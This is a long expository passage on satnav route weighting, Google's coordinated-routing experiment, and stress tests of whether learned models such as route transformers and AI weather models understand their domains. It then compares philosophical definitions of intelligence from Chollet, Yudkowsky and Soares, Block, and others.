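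On real roads, this extra delay is hard to calculate. *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*, from the University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies, describes a project that applies the same principle to fuel. The method is guaranteed to find the best routes for the whole system if the estimates are correct. The researchers are developing an approximation and testing it in simulations.

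A satnav that adds such a penalty suggests slower routes to some drivers for other people's benefit, and they can ignore it. A road charge would give them a financial reason to take those routes. *Spatio-temporal Road Charge*, a policy brief from the University of California Institute of Transportation Studies, proposes charges that vary by place and time to keep traffic off local streets.

Fuel is an easier cost to add because drivers pay for it themselves. According to a study cited in *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), routes chosen partly for sustainability might use about 5% less fuel than conventional ones. Google Maps already offers fuel-efficient routes, and according to Tom's Guide's *Google Maps actually defaults to the slowest route now*, it favours them unless the driver changes a setting.

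Google Research's *Introducing Mobility AI* estimates that this feature has helped avoid 2.9 million metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions in the United States. ESG News' *Google Expands AI Mobility Tools Across Brazil, Cutting Fuel Use and Emissions* reports an estimated saving of 2.1 million litres of fuel in Brazil in September 2025, or about 47 millilitres for each of 45 million users. Both totals are Google's own estimates and depend on what it assumes would have happened without the feature.

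Improving a route in one respect can make it worse in another. The survey also describes research on routes that avoid areas with more accidents or crime. These routes tend to be more complicated to follow. Routes with fewer turns put more traffic on highways. Kuncheria and colleagues warn that routing to save fuel may send more vehicles through neighbourhoods. They propose 23 measures for comparing routing strategies, including traffic on residential streets and near schools, and leave each city to decide how much each should count.

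### An experiment in ten cities

Alexandre Bayen, a transport researcher at Berkeley, has long argued that apps should deliberately spread drivers over different routes. In *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps*, Madrigal (2018) thought competing companies would be hard to persuade. Google has since tried a modest version with Bayen.

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the experiment, which ran for six months in ten large US cities. In each city, the researchers chose about 100 regularly congested stretches of road. They increased the penalty on these stretches in Google Maps, so that alternatives with similar travel times and road types ranked higher. This changed the recommended route on fewer than 2% of the trips they observed.

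The researchers switched the whole city between the normal and the modified system from day to day, then compared the days. An ordinary A/B test would have worked badly here, because diverting one group of drivers also reduces traffic for the other.

Speeds on the chosen stretches rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption rates there fell by an estimated 0.5% to 1.0%. Across all the roads that lost or gained traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% at the busiest times. The figures for all affected roads matter more, because the chosen stretches would also have become faster if the jams had only moved to other roads.

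According to unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026), the alternative routes took about 30 seconds longer than the fastest ones on average. If 2% of trips take 30 seconds longer, the average over all trips rises by 0.6 seconds. A 0.35% increase in speed saves about 2.7 seconds on a 13-minute trip made entirely on the affected roads. The detours would therefore save time overall if the average trip spent more than about a fifth of its time on those roads. This rough calculation suggests that very small detours can save more time than they add.

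The experiment is much better evidence that coordinated routing can work on real roads than a simulation would be, but it does not establish the long-term effect. Faster roads can attract people who would otherwise have travelled at another time or by train, and drivers had little opportunity to change their habits when the system changed from day to day. Bayen told reporters that the team had kept the changes small partly for this reason.

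Consent is another concern. Port, in *Google'i eksperiment kasvatas suurlinnades liikluskiirust paar protsenti*, a commentary for Estonia's public broadcaster, points out that drivers took longer routes without knowing it, and asks how much freedom people are willing to give up for a greater benefit. According to unwire.hk, Google hasn't said whether it told the cities beforehand. California's legislature has passed AB 2015, a bill that would make the state's transport agency study how navigation apps affect highways and local roads. In September 2026 it was awaiting the governor's decision.

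### Wrong weights and missing weights

In the case of the Nottingham gate, the satnav already took access into account but had a badly estimated weight for one road. Recorded trips exposed the mistake. Better data can also correct a travel time that is wrong because of roadworks.

In Leonia, the routes could have harmed residents even if every travel time had been right, because the weight didn't include that harm. More accurate travel times might even have made matters worse by revealing the shortcut sooner. Learning from more trips wouldn't reliably add the harm to the weight, since trips reflect what drivers care about and don't record a resident stuck in a driveway.

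Someone first has to decide that such a harm should count. Data are then useful again, for instance to estimate how much danger extra traffic creates outside a school, but they can't determine how many minutes drivers should give up to reduce that danger.

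## Does good performance show that a system has learned how its domain works?

A satnav can reroute a driver around any closed street because people gave it the street map. A learned system has only its training examples, and its score doesn't show what it learned from them. Suppose one program adds numbers by carrying digits, and another stores the answer to every sum of two two-digit numbers. Both get all of those sums right, but only the first can add 112 and 5. Many different models can do about equally well on the same prediction task, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

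In shortcut learning, a system learns a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. For example, a program that recognises cows by the grass they stand on will miss a cow on a beach.

A system may score well without even a good shortcut. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

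### A street map learned from directions

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could learn the map of Manhattan from directions alone. They used the pickup and drop-off points of real New York taxi rides and a map with 4,580 intersections. The taxi data didn't include routes, so they generated them in three ways: the shortest path, the shortest path after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and a random walk.

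The researchers wrote each route as a start, a destination and a series of compass directions, such as "north, north, east". They trained transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, to predict the next item. The networks never received the map itself.

Between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid on new pairs of start and destination. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. Almost every next turn was legal. A simple program could usually identify the current intersection from the network's internal numbers, which researchers often take as a sign that a network tracks the current location.

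Vafa and colleagues prove that a network that always allows exactly the legal next turns has recovered the map. But a network that is nearly always right may be far from recovering it. Suppose one corner is two blocks west of the river and another is five blocks west. A driver can turn east at both, so a network that confuses them still predicts a legal turn. The sequence "east, east, east" separates them, because it is possible from the farther corner but ends in the river from the nearer one.

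The researchers based two tests on such sequences:

- **Compression.** Two different routes lead to the same corner, with the same destination ahead. The network should allow the same onward directions after both. The score is the share of cases in which it does.
- **Distinction.** Two routes lead to different places. Recall is the share of the sequences that really separate them for which the network allows the sequence after one route and not after the other. Precision is the share of the network's own separating sequences that are correct.

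A network counts as allowing a sequence if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. All figures are percentages.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection recovered from internal numbers | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Shortest paths with altered lengths | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
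| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

(The legal turns are rounded up. No network was perfect.)

The researchers used 6,400 routes to reconstruct the map implied by the networks' directions. Their method kept the real intersections and used real streets until a route made that impossible. The resulting map still contained streets that ran in impossible directions, such as one labelled northwest that led east, and streets that would have needed flyovers above other streets. A few errors in an otherwise correct map don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstruction was much closer to Manhattan.

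### Forced detours

To test whether an odd map matters to someone who only wants directions, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each network's turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a closed road. They kept the destination reachable and checked whether the network still produced a valid route. The table gives the percentage of valid routes.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
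| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths with altered lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest-path training sequences average about 40 items, so with 1% of turns replaced, roughly a third of routes should contain a detour. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that one forced turn usually made a route invalid. An ordinary satnav would recalculate the route from the new junction.

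The reconstructed map with the impossible streets came from the random-walk network, which handled detours well. An incoherent map therefore doesn't always lead to bad directions, and the detour results are better evidence of what a driver would notice.

Random walks are poor examples of how to reach a destination, but they include streets and turns that efficient routes avoid. The network trained on them also had far more training data, 4.7 billion items compared with 120 million for shortest paths. The extra data alone probably doesn't explain its success. The network trained on altered street lengths was as large as the random-walk network and had 14 times as much data as the shortest-path network, but it handled detours no better than the shortest-path network did.

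Researchers trained one network on championship games of the board game Othello and another on synthetic games. Both did well on the usual tests. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, the network trained on synthetic games still produced legal games almost every time, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. So a system trained only on expert examples can score well but have little information about what to do after a mistake.

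### Predicting orbits without gravity

The follow-up asked what a network has learned that it can use for a different task. The German astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' orbits very precisely from geometric patterns. Isaac Newton's later law of gravitation explained those patterns and also applied to other problems:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

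In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it further on examples of the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. When they gave a comparison model the masses, velocities and relative positions directly, it recovered Newton's law every time.

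That comparison somewhat favored Newton. When a sun is far heavier than its planets, a planet's orbit barely depends on the planet's own mass, m₂, so the network may have had little chance to learn the role of m₂ from positions. This doesn't explain why it missed the dependence on distance, which can be inferred from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, in which they train a network further on many small, invented tasks. The answer to each task depends only on the true state of the domain, such as the position of the discs on an Othello board. A network that has learned to represent games by their board positions should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, and usually different answers for games that reach different ones.

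The Othello transformer's agreement on identical boards was 0.70 after training on 20 million games and 0.71 without that training. The other four types of network improved on this measure, but all five became worse at distinguishing different boards.

In a further experiment that suggests why, the researchers had an Othello network reconstruct the board. It often got some discs wrong, but the board it produced still had exactly the right legal moves. The network had recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move, which was all it was trained to do. Missing the rest would not lower its original score, however many games the researchers tested it on.

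### Disturbing the weather on purpose

Learned weather models look better on some tests of this kind. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, added artificial disturbances to Pangu-Weather and watched how they spread. They began with the average weather for a season, x̄, which is smoother than any real day in the training data. At each step they calculated

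x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

where x(t) is the weather at time t, N is the model's forecast for the next step and f is any added heating. The part in square brackets is the change that the model would make to the average weather anyway. Subtracting it holds the average weather still, so everything that happens afterwards comes from the disturbance.

Hakim and Masanam expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevents it. In the real atmosphere, waves and winds have to carry the effect outwards. Pangu-Weather behaved like the atmosphere in all four of their experiments:

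- Weak heating in the tropics produced waves that spread to higher latitudes over 20 days.
- A disturbance over the North Pacific in winter grew into realistic storms with fronts. The same experiment in summer produced much weaker ones.
- An area of low pressure about five kilometres up, with no wind to match, first drew air inwards. After six hours the wind had turned and blew almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure, as the Earth's rotation requires.
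- A weak low over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane only if its pressure was at least about 5 hPa below normal. When the researchers removed all moisture from the air, a low that had previously intensified quickly died out.

The wind experiment is especially good evidence because an area of low pressure with no matching wind rarely occurs at those latitudes. A model that had only memorised common sequences of weather maps would have had few similar examples to draw on. The hurricane result is easier to explain without assuming that the model learned physics, since dry air and the absence of hurricanes also go together in the training data.

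The agreement is mostly qualitative. Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier research instead of running the same experiments on a physical model, and they chose the four experiments themselves. They also found abrupt jumps where the forecast switched between Pangu-Weather's four networks, whose time steps are 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours.

### Errors that should have grown

Pangu-Weather did badly on another test of physics, the butterfly effect. If every error in a forecast's starting conditions doubled once a day, the forecast would stay useful for

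T = log₂(E / e) days

where e is the starting error and E is the error at which the forecast becomes useless. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would then add about ten days, and there would be no limit to how far ahead anyone could forecast. But in the atmosphere, very small errors grow much faster than large ones, mainly in thunderstorms and heavy rain. Each improvement in the measurements therefore adds less time, and even a tiny error ruins the forecast after about two weeks.

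Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, started several forecasts from conditions that differed by only a thousandth of the uncertainty in current forecasts. These differences grew very rapidly within hours in ICON, a German physical model. In Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model, they grew about as slowly as large errors do, and after three days their energy was too small by a factor of about 100,000.

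This did not show up in the usual score. Three days ahead, both models' errors for high-altitude wind were between 4.6 and 4.9 m/s, with Pangu-Weather's slightly lower. When starting errors were as large as those in real forecasts, the two models also agreed reasonably well on how errors grow after the first day.

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) repeated the test with five other models to check whether the result was specific to Pangu-Weather. The models were Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM, which calculates large air movements from physical equations and uses a neural network for the rest. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way.

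Like Pangu-Weather, Aurora showed no fast growth. The other four models showed some, but Selz and Craig traced it mainly to numerical noise. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM lost the fast growth completely when they ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. Growth that reflected a real property of the atmosphere shouldn't depend on the processor. None of the six models showed growth concentrated where it was raining.

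Selz and Craig think the training data are the most likely cause. The errors in the analyses that the models learn from are about a thousand times as large as the tiny changes in the test, so the models can't learn the effects of such changes from them. Training on squared error also rewards averaged forecasts, which should be nearly the same for two nearly identical starting states. A model can therefore fit its data and training objective and still be wrong about how the atmosphere behaves.

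Both studies used weather from a single date, 26 June 2021. They also had to use a physical model as the standard, because nobody can run the real atmosphere twice with one small change. But even coarse versions of ICON showed the butterfly effect, so the blurring in the learned models' forecasts doesn't fully explain why those models didn't show it.

### Storms stronger than any in training

A model's scores on observed record-breaking weather can't show whether it has learned something general, partly because weather that breaks a record in one place may be ordinary in another. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by choosing which storms a model could learn from. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

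The researchers trained FourCastNet on five versions of the ERA5 archive for 1979 to 2015. The first was complete. The second left out every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale. The third left out the same amount of data at random but kept those storms. The fourth left out the strong storms in only the western Pacific, and the fifth left out those in only the North Atlantic. The researchers trained five networks on each version and tested all 25 on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

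The networks trained on the complete archive and those trained with random gaps forecast the storms' intensification fairly well, but the networks trained without strong storms did not. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the first two groups fell below 970 hPa, the level for a Category 5 storm in ERA5, while those from the third group stayed above 980 hPa. The networks in the third group forecast weakening even when the researchers started them with a storm that was already stronger than any in their training data.

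All the versions scored about the same on global weather. The networks trained without strong storms also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the others. An engineer who compared only their average error would have had no reason to expect a failure.

Removing the storms of only one ocean from the training data harmed the forecasts much less. Those networks forecast that every tested storm in that ocean would intensify, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. They evidently applied what they had learned from storms elsewhere, although the rest of their input differs from ocean to ocean. Strong storms outside the tropics, which were in every network's training data, did not help in the same way. These storms can have equally low pressure, but they get their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones get it from condensing moisture.

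Forecasts of the 2024 Dubai floods may be a natural example of models learning from other regions. Messori and colleagues describe a study in which GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS forecast the rainfall up to eight days ahead, although the amount was about twice the region's maximum in the training data. The study attributes this to the models having learned from similar events in other parts of the world, a process it calls "translocation".

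Sun and colleagues also checked a balance of forces that holds approximately in real tropical cyclones above the lowest layer of air:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V

Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the wind around it, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward pull of the low pressure, and the right side is the pull needed to keep the wind circling. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts didn't satisfy this balance, even those from networks trained on the complete archive. Those networks still predicted the storms' pressure fairly well, so a network can forecast one quantity usefully without getting its physical relationship to another right.

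FourCastNet is no longer among the best models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer ones, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and Google's FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. After the researchers removed differences in overall strength, wind and pressure in the two models set up for operational forecasting depended on each other much as they do in ECMWF's analyses. These two models also outperformed ECMWF's physical ensemble by more near cyclones than globally.

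These are encouraging results, but a realistic statistical relationship between wind and pressure is a looser requirement than a balance of forces. The test also used storms that occurred, without first removing similar ones from the training data. (For record-breaking weather in general, *Beyond the record* (2026) disputes the claim that AI fails beyond historical extremes.)

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) offers a closer parallel to Sun and colleagues' experiment. It withheld extreme storms, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training of a program that generates rainstorms. The program still generated storms in the missing range when the researchers gave it a storm's initial rainfall and told it to produce an extreme one. This shows some ability to go beyond the training examples. Forecasting is harder because the model has to predict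 whether a storm will become extreme instead of being told.

### Choosing a test that can tell

Adding more ordinary cases to a test makes the score more precise, but it rarely separates a system that has learned how its domain works from one that has learned a good substitute for that knowledge, because both can get those cases right. A stress test uses cases on which the two should give different answers. In the studies above, the researchers did this by forcing detours, disturbing the weather in a controlled way or withholding extreme storms.

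Each method needs some independent knowledge of the right answer. The taxi experiment had a complete street map, and Hakim and Masanam could rely on well-established theory. Sun and colleagues could check against real storms, but they had to train 25 networks, and training that many larger models would be far more expensive. Such a test is harder to devise for a phone keyboard, since nobody has a complete set of rules for what people will type next.

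Failures also need careful interpretation. The shortest-path network and the random-walk network had similar designs, so the failure with detours is better evidence about the training routes than about what transformers can learn. Likewise, a weather model can't show the butterfly effect if the effect is absent from its data.

Passing a test supports a claim only about the kind of change it made. Pangu-Weather responded sensibly to a missing wind and wrongly to a tiny error, so "it has learned physics" and "it has only memorised patterns" are both too simple. In an essay about the cyclone experiment, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues connect it with philosophical questions about whether AI can "actually learn and understand". The experiment itself answers a narrower question, whether what FourCastNet learned from weak tropical storms carries over to the strongest ones. (Whether intelligence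 requires understanding is a further question.)

### When the score is enough

Someone who meets only familiar cases may not need a system that has learned how its domain works. A person typing "I am running late" wants the right word to appear, whether or not the keyboard's model represents anything about time. Any of Sun and colleagues' networks would have served farmers far from the tropics about equally well. Selz and Craig likewise see no sign so far that missing the butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts, because the errors in today's starting conditions are so much larger than the ones they tested, but they suspect it could matter in rare situations, such as heavy thunderstorms over North America.

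Users often can't tell when a case is unfamiliar to the system. The networks trained without strong storms forecast a moderate hurricane when a devastating one was coming, and nothing in the forecast indicated that it was unreliable. Detours are common because drivers miss turns every day, so the ordinary evaluation of a system that gives directions should include the detour test.

What counts as familiar also depends on the question. A forecaster can use Pangu-Weather to predict next Tuesday's weather without worrying about the butterfly effect, but a scientist who used it to find out how far ahead the weather can ever be forecast would wrongly conclude that there is no limit.

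## Is doing one job well a kind of intelligence?

A forecaster can use Pangu-Weather without deciding whether it is intelligent. The question matters more when people draw conclusions from a good score, for instance that a program that forecasts storms well must be able to learn other things. Whether such a program counts as intelligent depends on the definition. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, notes that two dozen prominent psychologists gave somewhat different definitions in 1986, and that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected about 70 by 2007. Narrow systems meet some of these definitions and not others because they have high skill without the breadth and quick learning that usually go with skill in people.

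### Prediction and steering

One of the broadest definitions comes from the AI-safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and an electric motor have little in common inside, but both turn some other form of energy into motion. Likewise, they consider anything that does the work of intelligence to be intelligent, whatever it is made of. That work is prediction and steering, where steering means bringing about one outcome rather than another. Their narrow examples are the stock market, which predicts short-term share prices, and the chess program Stockfish, which steers games towards checkmate.

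A weather model only predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that prediction has an objective score, and their argument also explains why keyboard engineers train on a logarithm. Suppose a forecaster thinks that rain is 80% likely. If the score were simply the probability given to whatever happened, an honest forecast would earn 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, but a claim of 100% would earn 0.80. The score would reward exaggeration. With the logarithm of that probability, a forecast of q earns on average

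0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 0.8. Honesty earns −0.50, a forecast of 90% earns −0.54, and a claim of 100% risks a score of minus infinity. Some other scores reward honesty too. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the logarithm because the total stays the same whether a forecaster answers one question about rain and wind together or two questions in turn.

Scoring forecasts this way is less objective in practice than it sounds. The logarithmic score needs probabilities, so it can't be applied directly to a model like GraphCast, which gives one value for each place. People also have to choose which cases to include and how to weight them, and that choice can reverse a ranking, as it did for HRES and Aurora on record heat.

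Two systems can be equally good at steering but have different goals, just as two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which roughly implies that anything that pursues outcomes without waste acts as if it combined probabilities with a utility function, a rule for how much each outcome is worth. A satnav fits this description unusually well, because its travel times are predictions and its penalties for tolls or U-turns represent preferences.

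If Stockfish counts as intelligent, a satnav can't be ruled out for not choosing its destination, because Stockfish doesn't choose checkmate as its goal either. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the best route to any destination, given any non-negative edge weights. The satnav does act less directly than Stockfish, since it only recommends a route for the driver to follow.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that very good prediction requires steering, because someone has to plan experiments and decide what to measure. A weather model does neither. Meteorologists choose where to put instruments and when to send an aircraft into a hurricane, so even by this definition, much of the intelligence in a forecasting centre is still human.

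The definition has no lower limit. Even a rule that tomorrow will be like today predicts the weather to some extent, so calling a weather model intelligent in this sense is of very little use without specifying how well it predicts and over what range. Yudkowsky and Soares don't mind if others use the word differently. They want to know what an AI system could do to the world, and for that purpose it makes sense to ignore how the system works. But their definition treats a system that learned quickly the same as one that needed enormous amounts of data.

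### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet argues that developers can make a system as skilled as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and have to learn to predict words in a language that is new to them and to their developers. Program A gets a quarter of the words right after 10,000 messages, and program B reaches the same level after ten million. They would now score the same on a test of top-1 accuracy, but Chollet would call A more intelligent, at least for tasks like this one.

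His formula expresses this as a ratio. Each task contributes roughly

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the full formula averages over tasks and over the training a system might receive. Chollet measures the last three quantities relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the part of that program that the system's starting state already supplies. Experience is the new and relevant information that training offers, added up step by step, so a slow learner who needs the same lesson many times accumulates more of it. Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution is still missing, given the starting state and the simplest program that fits the training examples.

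The following figures are invented, and value and skill both equal 1. The developers of program C already know the language and have written most of its rules into the program.

| Program | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Program C does badly because its built-in rules count as priors and leave it almost nothing to work out. Nobody can calculate such figures exactly for a real system, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet accepts that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge is impractical and recommends comparing systems that start with similar knowledge. He also says that his definition of intelligence is not the "one true" definition.

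He distinguishes a learning system from the program it produces. In Gboard's case, the learning system is the training procedure together with the untrained network. The finished network on the phone is a product, and Chollet locates the intelligence in the process that makes such products. The process isn't especially efficient either. Federated training used 600 million sentences, and a person who read one every five seconds without sleeping would need 95 years to get through them. (In its favour, the network started with almost no knowledge of language.)

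Chollet holds that a program that people have proved correct, such as a sorting algorithm, doesn't generalize at all, since no uncertainty remains. The same goes for Dijkstra's algorithm, so the part of a satnav that looks most like reasoning shows no intelligence in his sense. The learned travel-time model does at least have to estimate times for trips that weren't in its training data, and DiDi's version also keeps learning from recent trips while people are using it. Even so, Chollet would call this "local generalization", the ability to handle new cases of a familiar kind.

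Chollet's account explains why Minsky's definition of AI seemed so plausible. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been able to learn it, and could probably have learned much else. People get used to inferring general ability from skill. The inference fails for a machine that acquired the skill in another way, and Chollet thinks this mistake underlies complaints about moving goalposts.

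Chollet's definition still leaves out part of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. An experienced meteorologist can read a weather map far better than a student, but his formula doesn't count expertise itself. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, which is flexible reasoning about new problems, from crystallized intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skills. Chollet's definition is about the fluid kind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, count both and see no neutral way to weigh one against the other.

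The disagreement matters little to someone buying a satnav. Chollet considers task performance a perfectly appropriate measure when people only want the system to do the task as specified.

### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of a machine whose skill comes from its programmers. They have stored every sensible conversation of up to an hour in a table. The machine finds the conversation so far in the table and gives the reply that comes next. It could pass for a person, but Block concluded that it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking when they chose the replies.

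A keyboard could work the same way, with a table of the best three suggestions for every twelve-word sequence. With the 30,000-word vocabulary of Gboard's newer network, the table would need 30,000¹², or about 5 × 10⁵³, entries, roughly 4,000 times the number of atoms in the Earth. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but even a small fraction would be far too many to store.

Block's argument only requires that a lookup-table machine be conceivable. If two machines could behave identically and only one were intelligent, intelligence can't consist in behaviour alone. This is a serious problem for anyone who defines intelligence as doing the work, since the table does the work perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that they want a definition for machines that might exist.

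Block's argument is a weaker objection when performance is treated only as evidence of intelligence. No real machine can store responses to all possible sentences, so a program that does well on a wide variety of new ones must be using something more compact than the complete table in Block's machine. It might still be using one of many simpler shortcuts.

Chollet describes a program that stores past situations, finds the one most similar to the present and repeats the response that worked there. Storing more situations doesn't change its ability to generalize, yet it could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited examples. Storing examples can even beat a simple rule. Suppose −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both. If −0.1 then turns out to be true, the rule gets it wrong, but a program that copies the label of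 the nearest stored number gets it right.

In 2019 Chollet thought that deep-learning systems in general were conceptually similar to a table that looks up the nearest past case. That now looks too harsh for the weather models. When Pangu-Weather was given an artificial low-pressure system without matching winds, it turned the wind around the low in a realistic direction, even though its training data had few close matches. Copying the nearest past case is a poor explanation of this result, though the result doesn't show how general the model's learning is.

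### Where the satnav ends

Block and Chollet both look for intelligence in whatever produced the behaviour. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, so a good score does count. But unlike Block and Chollet, they argue that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its context, never to the agent alone.

The argument begins with a battery, a wire and a socket. They can light a bulb when connected properly, but none of them can do so alone, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to the whole circuit. The argument then turns to navigation, with cases adapted from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has Alzheimer's disease but can eventually reach a museum in Manhattan, because the regular street grid limits how lost he can get. A man with the same condition and a notebook of directions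 gets there much faster. A third man, who has lost his phone in the woods, can't get back to his car at all. All three have the same impairment, and the differences in how well they navigate come from the grid, the notebook and the woods.

To decide what belongs to the intelligent system, Barack and Jaegle look for the smallest set of parts that can do the task, then leave out anything that nearly every task requires. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it to play tennis, so oxygen isn't part of the system. Electricity isn't part of a satnav's system for the same reason. The road map and the travel times from other people's phones are specific to the task, so they are part of it. The driver is too if the task is to get someone to the airport rather than just to find a route there.

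The weather models provide good evidence that performance depends on the setting. ECMWF's old AIFS model became less accurate at forecasting near-surface temperature when engineers gave it an improved analysis of the current weather, although the network hadn't changed.

Hernández-Orallo draws a related distinction from the user's side between externalisation, where a person hands a task over to a machine, and extension, where the machine becomes part of how the person does it. He counts phone navigation as extension. He accepts that some unaided abilities may weaken, as memory for facts seems to when people can look everything up, but considers the person and the tool together more capable, provided the tool doesn't fail. Navigation is a convincing example, but his claim that suggestions make young people text fast fits badly with the typing studies. An extension has to improve what the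 person can do, and checking this requires testing the person with and without it.

Someone could accept all this evidence and still reject Barack and Jaegle's conclusion. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide in the air isn't part of the plant. Similarly, a satnav may have the ability to find routes and merely need a map to use it. Barack and Jaegle call this problem "profound", and they don't claim that their two conditions settle every case. Either way, without a description of the setting, a score is little help in predicting what the system will do elsewhere.

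### Many tasks instead of one

If one task is too few to establish intelligence, the obvious remedy is to use more. Legg and Hutter condensed their collection of definitions into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also gave it a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), with the sum running over every computable environment μ

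V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of system π in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The formula is a version of Hernández-Orallo's weighted average in which each environment's simplicity determines its weight. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 30.

This measure of universal intelligence gives a narrow system some intelligence, but possibly very little. A real road network takes an enormous number of bits to describe, so a satnav that found perfect routes on it would add almost nothing to its total score. A program that could solve a handful of trivial puzzles would outrank the satnav. That may be the right result for such a measure, but it is far from what people need to know about a satnav.

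Chollet objects to any such absolute scale because human intelligence is specialised too. People are very good at finding the shortest tour through a small number of points on a page. When asked for the longest tour instead, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. He would therefore measure intelligence over tasks that matter to humans and state that choice explicitly.

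Barack and Jaegle argue that no choice of tasks makes a test result general, because even a broad test suite "defines a specific task", namely to do well on that suite. Suppose one system scores 1.0 on one test and 0 on another, while a second system scores 0.5 on both. If the tests have equal weight, the systems are equally intelligent, but a small change in the weights puts one or the other ahead. They conclude that a truly general intelligence is an incoherent idea unless someone specifies the tasks and contexts. This conclusion is stronger than the example supports, because two systems may be impossible to rank even though one can plainly do many more things.

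Chilson and Schwitzgebel keep the idea of breadth but reject a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. They argue that any formula that gave a system an intelligence of, say, 3.56 would have an equally plausible rival that gave a very different number. They see no sharp break between narrow and general systems, since every system is narrow in some ways. Judging a self-driving car by its chess would be like a dolphin judging people by their echolocation. On this view, all three narrow systems have some intelligence, even though people supplied their goals.

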